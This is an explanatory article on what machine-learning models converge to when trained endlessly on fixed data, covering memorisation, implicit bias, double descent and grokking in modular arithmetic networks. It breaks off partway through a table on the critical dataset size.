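# Unlimited training on a fixed dataset or environment: what models converge to

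## What it means to train without end on the same data

A machine-learning system improves by training on examples, and because the supply is usually finite, engineers use the same ones many times. The *fixed-data limit* is the end point, if there is one, of training forever on a dataset or environment that does not change. At that point, the system could hold a stored table of answers, a general rule that also works on new cases, or a mixture of the two.

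GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion, according to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a projection that developers may use up the public supply of text as early as 2028. Repeating text is the obvious way to keep training after that.

### Models, losses and steps

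A *model* is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its *parameters*. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label. A *loss* function condenses the model's mistakes into one number, which is small when the outputs match the right answers. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. The usual method is to work out the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and move all the parameters slightly the opposite way. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write the update as

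$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_B(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ updates, $\eta$ (the learning rate) sets the size of the move, and $B$ is a *mini-batch*, the handful of examples that go into the loss this time. One update is a *training step*. One pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*: with 50,000 pictures and mini-batches of 128, that takes 391 steps.

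*Training error* is the share of training examples that the model gets wrong. *Test error* is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that were not used in training, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. A model *interpolates* when it fits every training example exactly, so that its training error is zero. Models that interpolate can still have very different test errors. Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign overfitting, where the model fits every noisy data point and is still nearly right everywhere else, from tempered overfitting, which noticeably worsens test error, and catastrophic overfitting, where predictions between the data points are worthless.

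In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, for what it does, but isn't given the correct actions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard formalism, which consists of states, available actions, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state. A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to the end, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the total reward over an episode. The agent's actions affect which states it visits, so its data change as its policy changes, even when the environment is fixed.

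### Three things "fixed" can mean

In the simplest case, a model trains on a fixed, finite dataset, such as 50,000 labelled pictures. The dataset contains every picture the model can see in training, along with its label.

A game-playing agent may instead have a finite list of *training levels*, which are starting situations or layouts that repeat. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games that Kirk and colleagues use as their example, a number called the seed determines each level, and the usual protocol trains the agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. The agent can move through each level in many ways, so it meets far more than 200 situations, but the layouts still repeat.

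Sometimes an agent is trained and tested in the same single environment, and whether its episodes repeat depends on chance events inside that environment. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that simulators are deterministic programs whose only noise comes from a random seed. If the seed is fixed, enough training exhausts the noise, and memorisation, they write, is "inevitable". An *open-loop policy*, which plays a fixed list of actions whatever happens, can then match a *closed-loop policy*, which reacts to what it observes. If every episode uses a new seed, the same program can keep producing new episodes indefinitely. Generalising does not always require many seeds. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards, their agents overfitted with very few training seeds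 but generalised well from about ten.

With unlimited fresh data, by contrast, every step uses new examples. The model's error on each mini-batch is measured before it trains on that batch, so training error and test error are the same apart from sampling noise. Memorizing past answers doesn't reduce this error, because the same questions don't come up again (unless there are so few possible questions that the model can memorize every answer).

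Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared training on reused data with training on fresh data in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. One copy of a network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, while another took the same number of steps on 5 million images, each used once. No suitable real dataset was that large, so they generated synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two copies reached very similar test performance, and across 500 randomly chosen network designs the difference was often within 3%. The researchers had to stop each comparison once the reused-data network's training error fell to 1%, because after that the fresh-data network keeps improving while the other nearly stops changing. Their result therefore applies only to training before the fixed-data limit.

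Yan and colleagues study longer training in a much simpler case, fitting a linear formula to $N$ noisy examples. While the number of epochs is far below $\log N$, each repeat of the data helps nearly as much as a new dataset of the same size. Once the number of epochs is far above $\log N$, the error settles at a level that depends on $N$ and not on the number of epochs.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

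Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made people take the lookup possibility seriously with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and kept the new labels fixed from epoch to epoch, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" throughout training. Then they trained ordinary networks with ordinary settings.

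Trained on random labels, a small Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on the test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. Trained on the true labels, with the same safeguards against overfitting switched off, it reached 100% in training and 85.75% on the test. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the random training labels right, even though nobody had tuned its settings for the task. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit the training data when the pictures were pure noise.

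So a network can reach perfect training accuracy just by memorising the answers. Yet the same network generalises when the labels are meaningful, even though it has room to memorise them all, so its size doesn't determine which it does. When the researchers scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the scrambled share. Evidently a single network can learn the pattern that remains and memorise the rest.

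"Lookup" is a slightly loose word here, because a lookup table has no entry for an unseen picture, whereas a network always returns an output. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different random starting parameters on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on unseen pictures they became increasingly confident and disagreed with each other more and more. Their outputs on the unseen pictures depended largely on their starting parameters.

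The networks also did not store each picture separately. The number of times a picture had to come up before the network reached 95% training accuracy fell as the dataset grew, roughly as $a + b/n$ for $n$ pictures, with $a$ about 34.7 for random labels and 10.3 for true ones. For random labels, the number also fell when Attri and Guth scaled the mini-batches and learning rate to keep the steps per epoch roughly constant. This is evidence against explaining the fall by a fixed number of start-up steps, which would also produce a $b/n$ term because larger datasets normally have more steps per epoch. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

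### Ties and strict winners

From here on, a *memorising solution* is a model that gets training cases right by storing facts specific to them, and fails on new ones. A *generalising solution* gets them right by a rule that also works on new cases. Take a training set of four additions, and a fifth that is not in it:

| Sum | In training? | Stored list | Rule of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | yes | 5 | 5 |
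| 4 + 1 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| 6 + 2 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| 3 + 7 | yes | 10 | 10 |
| 5 + 4 | no | no entry | 9 |

The list and the rule both have zero training error, so they *tie on the training objective*, and a million further epochs on the four sums would not break the tie. Which one training reaches depends on something else, such as the starting parameters or the optimiser's *implicit bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Such ties are common. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues note that even a linear model has infinitely many exact fits once it has more parameters than examples. Solutions that tie on the training objective do not all generalise equally well.

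Suppose someone copied the fourth sum wrongly, as 3 + 7 = 11. The rule now fits three of the four sums, while the list fits all four. Enough optimisation will favour the list, or a hybrid that adds properly and stores the one exception. Real datasets contain many such errors, and Nakkiran and colleagues describe how they affect what a classifier converges to. Say that 80% of pictures of a certain blurry kind are labelled "dog" and 20% are labelled "cat". With endless fresh data, a classifier converges on labelling every such picture "dog". A classifier that fits a finite sample exactly will label about a fifth of new pictures of this kind "cat".

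A model that both memorizes and generalizes should count as a separate end point. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this hybrid with training data in which a fraction of the labels are random and the rest follow a rule. The same model gets one score for recalling the random labels and another for applying the rule to new cases.

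Other changes can make the rule score strictly better than the list. *Weight decay* is a penalty on large parameters that keeps shrinking them throughout training. A list gets longer with every example and the rule of addition doesn't, so with enough examples the list may need larger parameters and score worse on training loss and penalty combined. This is one proposed explanation of *grokking*, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. In reinforcement learning, randomness can also favour the rule. If the maze changes randomly before every episode, a memorised list of moves will fail.

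Even when one model scores strictly better than the others, gradient descent may fail to find it. Models with the same accuracy can also differ in loss, since the usual loss for classifiers keeps falling as a model grows more confident in answers that are already right.

### When the end point is missing or out of reach

As a result, there may be no best parameters for training to reach. For example, if a model has a single parameter $w$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, raising $w$ always lowers the loss, but no value of $w$ brings it to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on a loss of this kind makes the loss approach zero while the parameters grow forever.

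The direction of the parameters, meaning their proportions to one another, does converge, and for a linear classifier it determines the predicted labels. But for almost every dataset, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, so a run of a million steps would have to continue to a trillion. A theorem about the limit can therefore be true without describing any run that anyone will carry out.

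Where a very long run ends up can also depend on the computer's number format, or on an optimiser constant that most people never change. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network without weight decay had all its training answers right, the updates mostly scaled up its output scores without changing its predictions, until rounding error stopped learning. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports when this rounding happens. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, standard code rounds the gradient on the right answer's score to zero once that score leads the combined others by about 16.6. In the coarser bf16 format, the figure is about 5.5. With corrected code, the lead kept growing without weight decay, but with weight decay it levelled off near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$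 is a small constant in Adam, the usual optimiser. The default $\epsilon$ gives a lead of about 18.4.

### Goals, lookup or neither

For agents, the interesting question is whether training converges to *goal-directed behaviour*, which means choosing actions for their expected effect on an outcome, in a way that carries over to new situations. An agent with perfect scores on ten training mazes may be planning routes to the rewarded objects, replaying ten lists of moves, or following habits that happen to suit those ten layouts. The training score is the same in each case.

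In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on pools of 10 to 10,000 mazes for up to a billion steps. The best agents reached the maximum training reward at every pool size. Agents trained on only ten mazes did badly on new ones. Larger pools gave better results, and many agents' test scores then stayed level however long training continued. A low score on new mazes is evidence against general pursuit of the reward, but a high score is weaker evidence for it, because good habits might also carry over to new mazes. Whether endless training on fixed material leads to general goal pursuit, lookup or neither therefore depends on factors other than the training score.

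## Linear models, where the end point can be calculated

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. When it has more weights than training examples, many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and a few lines of algebra show which of them training converges to if it continues forever.

### Two weights, one example

For example, a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The true weights are (1, 2), and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with label 5. All weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit it exactly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (3.4, 0.8). Training starts at (3, 0), where the model outputs 3 for this input.

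The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$. Its gradient is the error times the input, so every update moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (3, 0), the only exact fit they can reach is (3.4, 0.8). The error is zero there, so the gradient is also zero and the weights stop changing.

For the new input (2, −1), the correct output is 0, but the trained model outputs 2 × 3.4 − 0.8 = 6, the same as before training. No update changes this output because (2, −1) is at right angles to (1, 2).

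Of all the exact fits, (3.4, 0.8) is the closest to the starting weights. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey, gives the general rule: in linear regression, gradient descent with very small steps converges to the exact fit nearest the start. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, write out the weights after infinite training, which in simplified notation are

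$$w_\infty = w_{\min} + P_\perp w_0$$

Here $w_{\min}$ is the *minimum-norm* solution, the exact fit with the shortest weight vector, and $P_\perp w_0$ is the part of the starting weights $w_0$ at right angles to all the training inputs. In the example, $w_{\min}$ is (1, 2) and $P_\perp w_0$ is (2.4, −1.2). If training had started at (0, 0), $P_\perp w_0$ would have been zero and training would have ended at the true weights.

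This is the simplest form of implicit bias. The loss contains no term for distance or length, yet gradient descent ends at one particular fit because of how it updates the weights. The model gets its training example right, but its answer to the new question comes from the starting weights. In much the same way, the outputs of the networks that Attri and Guth trained on random labels depended on the starting parameters when the networks were given unseen pictures.

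### A small penalty and a long wait

Now add weight decay, in the form of a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\|w\|^2 = w_1^2 + w_2^2$. It's easiest to treat training as continuous, with time equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Let $p$ be the model's answer on the training input and $q$ its answer on (2, −1). Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 25 - (5+\lambda)\,p, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -\lambda q$$

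The training error shrinks at rate $5 + \lambda$ until only a remainder of about $\lambda$ is left, because of the penalty. The model's answer on the new input follows $q = 6e^{-\lambda t}$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the training error falls a hundredfold in less than one time unit, while the same reduction in test error takes about 4,600 time units. At a learning rate of 0.1, the training error takes seven steps to fall this far and the test error takes 46,000.

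| Time | Weights | Answer on (1, 2) | Answer on (2, −1) | Test error if the truth is (1, 2) | Test error if the truth is (3.4, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | (3.39, 0.80) | 4.999 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.01 |
| 693 | (2.20, 1.40) | 4.999 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4,605 | (1.02, 1.99) | 4.999 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.94 |
| Limit | (1.00, 2.00) | 4.999 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

This is delayed generalisation in two dimensions. The model fits its data almost at once, but its prediction for the new input stays wrong for thousands of time units while weight decay slowly removes what remains of the initial weights.

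The last column shows the same training run with different true weights, (3.4, 0.8). The training label is still 5, so the data, the losses and the path of the weights are unchanged. But the correct answer on (2, −1) is now 6. The model gives that answer at the start, and weight decay gradually moves its prediction away from 6. Without weight decay, training would have ended exactly at the true weights.

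Weight decay favours short weight vectors, which helps here only if the true weight vector is also short. Nobody can determine from the training data whether it is, no matter how long the model trains.

### Classifiers: endless growth in a settled direction

Training a linear regression can stop at an exact fit. A linear classifier trained with logistic loss has no such end point, because once it labels every example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so only the direction of the weights converges. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the classes with the largest margin.

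A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its *margin* is the distance from that boundary to the nearest training example. The *maximum-margin* separator is the boundary that leaves the widest gap. With labels $y_n$ of +1 or −1, gradient descent on separable data follows

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector with $y_n\,\hat{w}\cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every training example, which is another way to describe the maximum-margin separator. For almost every dataset $\rho(t)$ stays bounded, so the growing first term eventually swamps it. The starting weights stop mattering too. In this respect the classifier differs from linear regression without weight decay, where part of the start survives forever.

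The margin matters because of the shape of the loss. Call $y_n\,w\cdot x_n$ an example's score. A correctly classified example with score $s$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$, so an example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as an equally large one with a score of 20. This imbalance increases as the weights grow, so in the end only the examples closest to the boundary influence it.

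As the weights keep growing, the classifier becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. If the limiting boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss therefore rises without bound. Soudry and colleagues saw the loss begin to rise this way in a convolutional network (a standard design for images) trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its held-out error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would have missed most of the improvement in error.

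A different optimiser can lead to a different boundary. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study Adam without its small stability constant $\epsilon$. They find that it favours a margin defined by the largest single weight rather than by the length of the weight vector. An earlier analysis that kept a stability constant found a bias towards the same margin as gradient descent, because the constant dominates at infinite time. In ordinary runs the constant is negligible throughout, so the exact limit can fail to describe a long but finite run.

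According to Vardi's survey, the scale of the starting weights in certain simple linear networks doesn't affect the solution that training converges to in the limit, but it largely determines which solution the network has reached if training stops at a loss of $10^{-10}$.

### Proofs of delayed generalisation

*Ridge regression* is linear regression with the same squared penalty as in the two-weight example. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that ridge regression can go through every stage of grokking. The proof assumes that a linear rule with weights $\theta^*$ produces the labels without noise, and that the model has more weights than examples and starts from random values. The model first fits the training data, but continues to predict poorly on new inputs for a long time. Its test error eventually becomes arbitrarily small, given enough examples and a small enough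 penalty.

The mechanism is the one in the table. Updates from the data quickly correct the part of the weights that lies in directions the training inputs cover. Only weight decay acts on the rest, which shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ per step. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution scaled by the number of weights, and with the same error threshold $\epsilon$ for training and test, the bounds are

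$$t_1 \le \frac{n\ln(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\,\lambda^{+}_{\min}}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\!\big((m-n)\nu^2/(8m\epsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}$$

Here $t_1$ is the last step at which the training error is above the threshold, and $t_2$ is the first at which the test error is below it. The model has $m$ weights, initialized with variance $\nu^2$, and is trained on $n$ examples. $\lambda^{+}_{\min}$ measures how strongly the data cover their weakest direction. Xu and colleagues' default experiment has 100 examples, 1,000 weights, $\eta = 1$, $\nu^2 = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a threshold of 0.01. With those values, the test error cannot fall below the threshold before about step 12,000. The training error falls below it within about 1,500 steps, using the usual large-matrix estimate of 0.47 for $\lambda^{+}_{\min}$.

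Increasing the weight decay $\lambda$ tenfold cuts the delay to about a tenth, as long as $\lambda$ stays small, because $t_2$ grows like $1/\lambda$. Smaller starting weights also shorten the delay, but only logarithmically. Fewer examples lengthen it, because the model fits them sooner. For small $\lambda$, the model eventually reaches the solution that training from zero without weight decay would have reached directly, so the long delay is due to the nonzero starting weights.

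The proof of eventual success also requires a minimum number of examples, which grows with the fourth power of the length of $\theta^*$. This condition excludes cases like the last column of the table, where one example is far too few to justify a preference for short weights.

The error in these models falls smoothly, but Xu and colleagues reproduced the familiar plateau and jump by counting an answer as correct only if it was within a set tolerance of the true value. In the two-weight example, a tolerance of 0.06 would give a test score of zero until time 4,605 and a perfect score afterwards.

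Delay can have causes other than weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, give each example one small "core" number, $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, whose sign always matches the label, and $d$ "nuisance" numbers of pure noise. Their model multiplies the core number by a product of two weights, $uv$, and each nuisance number by its own weight. The nuisance weights quickly fit chance patterns in the training set, which is enough to classify most of its examples correctly. The core contribution grows slowly because $\varepsilon$ is small and because the gradient on $u$ is proportional to $v$ and the gradient on $v$ is proportional to $u$.

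With $n$ examples and $d$ somewhat below $n$, the delay without weight decay is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{2(1-d/n)\,\varepsilon}$$

For 400 examples, 360 nuisance numbers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 500 time units, multiplied by a factor that grows as the starting value of the core contribution shrinks. A weight decay of 0.001 prevents the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy in this setting.

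The reason for the delay differs from that in ridge regression. With fewer nuisance numbers than examples, noise alone can't fit the labels exactly, so the training loss stays above zero during the plateau and gradient descent keeps increasing the core weights. The generalising solution has a strictly lower training loss, but gradient descent is slow to find it. With more nuisance numbers than examples, noise can fit every label exactly. Gradient descent then stops increasing the core weights, and test accuracy ends at chance. Test accuracy can be flat at high training accuracy in either case, so a researcher deciding whether to train for longer can check whether the training loss is still falling.

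### What noisy labels change

Suppose someone records the label in the two-weight example as 6 when the true value is 5. Training from (3, 0) without weight decay now ends at (3.6, 1.2), where the model predicts 6 for the input (1, 2). Further training doesn't correct this, because a model that fits its data exactly also reproduces the errors in that data.

Fitting the noise can still do little damage to predictions away from the training points. Lavie and colleagues fit noisy points with a polynomial that has more terms than there are points. Gradient descent from zero fits as much of the data as possible with the low-degree terms and uses the high-degree terms sparingly, to absorb the leftover noise, so the overfitting is benign.

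Endless training is riskier if the classifier's probabilities matter. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) compares stopped and endless training on noisy labels. If training stops at a suitable time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. In the limit of endless training, the probabilities are badly wrong and the expected loss on new data is unbounded, even though the predicted labels may still be good.

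With noisy data, test error may also fall, rise and then fall again as the epochs go by. The name for this is *epoch-wise double descent*. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derive it for linear regression with many more examples than weights, so it doesn't depend on having spare parameters. In their formula, each input feature $i$ adds its own term to the test error after $t$ steps:

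$$U_i(t) = A_i\,r_i^{2t} + \frac{v}{n}\big(1-r_i^{t}\big)^2, \qquad r_i = 1-\eta_i s_i^2$$

Here $A_i$ is the feature's share of the initial error, $v$ is the variance of the label noise, and $n$ is the number of examples. Each step leaves a fraction $r_i$ of what remained to be learned about the feature, and $r_i$ depends on the step size $\eta_i$ and the feature's spread $s_i$.

The first part of the formula is what the model has yet to learn about the feature, which shrinks during training. The second is the noise the model has fitted, which grows. Together they form a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point comes earlier for features with a larger spread.

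Heckel and Yilmaz's example has two features that contribute equally to the initial error, with spreads of 1 and 0.15. The model learns the wide feature about 44 times as fast, so it is already fitting noise through that feature when it has barely started learning the narrow one. The error from each feature follows a U-shaped curve during training, and the sum of the two curves has a hump in the middle. Using larger steps for the narrow feature makes the two low points coincide, which removes the hump and gives a lower minimum error. Each curve ends above its lowest point, so even after a second descent, training forever doesn't give the lowest error in this model.

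The amount of noise also matters. Stephenson and Lee analysed a linear model in which noise affects only the directions that are quick to learn. When the model has about as many weights as examples, test error falls throughout training if there is little noise. With more noise, the error follows a double descent and is lowest at the end. With still more, it is lowest at the early minimum. They then trained ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels. Double descent appeared in the wider versions above roughly 2.5% noise, and at higher noise levels the error no longer fell as low in the second descent as in the first.

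Much longer runs confirm that exact fitting doesn't determine what happens to the test loss. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels and trained three plain networks of different depths. The deepest network learned only the correctly labelled pictures for its first 100 epochs, then learned the wrong labels too. Its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000, then fell until the run ended at epoch 100,000. The two shallower networks trained for a million epochs and fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but neither had a second descent in test loss.

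Two further results limit how far anyone should generalise from such curves. In the networks studied in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), double descent disappeared without label noise. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the second descent doesn't last in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. With enough training, every sufficiently expressive model moved back towards memorising.

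### What carries over to deep networks

Very wide networks can train with their parameters hardly moving from their initial values. In this *lazy* regime, a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and according to Lavie and colleagues, the regression results hold almost unchanged. Networks used in practice are often far from this regime because their internal features adapt during training.

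For classification, the theory covers some networks whose features do change. Vardi describes the result for *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. Once the training loss is low enough, gradient descent with very small steps drives it to zero and the direction of the parameters converges. The limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every maximum-margin solution must meet. But some points that meet these conditions aren't even locally optimal, so the proof doesn't show that the limit has the maximum margin.

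*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended this to networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It too assumes that training has already made the loss small. For Adam and Muon, another recent optimiser, Gronich and Vardi assume that the direction converges and prove only what its limit must be.

A large margin in a deep network is also weaker evidence of generalisation than in a linear one. The theorems concern the margin relative to the size of all the network's parameters, and Soudry and colleagues point out that many different solutions can share the largest margin. Vardi adds that it is unclear whether the known margin-based guarantees are tight enough to explain performance on datasets of realistic size.

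The grokking proof applies even more narrowly. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a small nonlinear network on 50 examples whose correct output was always zero, and the delay before generalisation depended on weight decay and starting scale much as in ridge regression. Their proof does not cover that network or noisy labels, and they warn that with noisy labels a very small weight decay may prevent generalisation altogether. Researchers first described grokking in networks learning modular arithmetic, and the evidence for those networks comes mainly from experiments.

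## Modular arithmetic: memorising first, generalising later

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 = 2, because counting restarts at 0 after 11. The table of all such sums is finite, so researchers studying grokking can train a network on part of it for as long as they like, then test the network on every remaining entry.

### The original experiment

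In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in the blanks of such tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 20 × 5 = 100 and 100 is 3 more than 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 20 comes after 19, and the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it. The network was a *transformer*, the design behind most language models, with about 400,000 parameters, and it trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

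Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the other half of the table until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000. At step 50,000, after fifty times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training data, it would have been reasonable to conclude that it had only memorised that data.

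The delay before generalisation depended heavily on how much of the table was in the training set. Power and colleagues measured this on a different operation, combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held around 25–30% of the table, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% takes five to eight times as many steps. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together.

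On some tables, the networks did not generalise within the allotted steps. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, none did, even with 95% of the table in training. Most of these experiments had a budget of 100,000 steps, by which point the division run had barely begun to generalise either (though it had no weight decay, which would have helped). The failures therefore don't show whether the networks would have generalised with longer training.

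### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network trained on addition modulo 113 computes, which a high test score doesn't show. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all the training pairs in every step. The network soon fitted these pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

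They found that the network turns addition into rotation. It assigns each number $a$ the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a whole number called a frequency, so that the numbers sit around a circle and adding them means adding their angles. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines these with the school formulas for $\sin(x+y)$ and $\cos(x+y)$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score

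$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\Big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. The candidate with the highest score is the network's answer.

Take 100 + 20, which is 7 modulo 113. For $c = 7$, the bracket is 100 + 20 − 7 = 113, so every cosine equals 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had a weight of 1, the answer 7 would score 5 and the answer 8 would score −1.97. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998 and the right answer would score 1. With all five frequencies, 15 would score only 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

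To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

This is one of the clearest cases of a generalising solution found inside a network. But the network can only take 113 numbers as input, so the "new cases" are just the 70% of the table left out of training.

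A network can also follow a rule that researchers fail to recognise. Earlier analyses of multiplication modulo a prime had found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the dense mixture to the choice of analysis. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 81 is $3^2 \times 3^4 = 3^6$, which equals 51 modulo 113. When the analysis arranges the numbers by exponent, it finds only a few frequencies, as with addition, and shows that the network is adding the exponents on a circle.

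### The rule forms before test accuracy moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. They removed the five from the output scores and measured the training loss. The loss stays low if the network has memorised its answers, because it then hardly needs those frequencies, but is high if the network uses the rule.

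Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised and made no use of the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its training and test losses stayed flat. The rule was in place well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came only in the last phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

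Flat curves are therefore weak evidence that a network has reached its end point. In one of the linear models with delayed generalisation, a falling training loss showed that the model was still changing. Training loss would not have revealed the change here, but the total size of the weights kept falling, slowly while the rule formed and faster during the jump.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

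*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of why the rule replaces the memorised answers. It treats the network as containing two *circuits*, internal mechanisms that turn an input into output scores. One has memorised the training pairs and the other applies the rule, and both get every training pair right.

With weight decay, training has to balance the training loss against a penalty on large parameters, because raising the scores of the correct answers lowers the loss but requires larger parameters.

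Suppose the rule needs smaller parameters than the stored answers to produce scores of the same size. Varma and colleagues call it the more *efficient* circuit. Strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers can then keep the training scores the same while lowering the weight decay penalty. Gradient descent moves in that direction, and test accuracy improves as a side effect.

Explaining the delay also requires assuming that the rule is slower to learn than the memorised answers. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made answer tables, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training data. Gradient descent could adjust the strength of each. The simulation reproduced grokking when the fully correct table needed smaller weights for the same output but was slower to strengthen. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay,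 and when the fully correct table needed larger weights, the test loss never fell. The simulation doesn't explain why the rule is slower to learn, which they list as an open question.

### The critical dataset size

Memorising the answers requires larger parameters with each new example, but using the rule doesn't, so the rule requires smaller parameters than memorising only when there is enough data.

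Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit implementing the rule needs parameters of size 100 to produce output scores of a given size, whatever the dataset, and that a memorising circuit needs parameters of size 0.5 per example to produce scores of the same size.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 100 | memorising |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | neither |
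| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | the rule |

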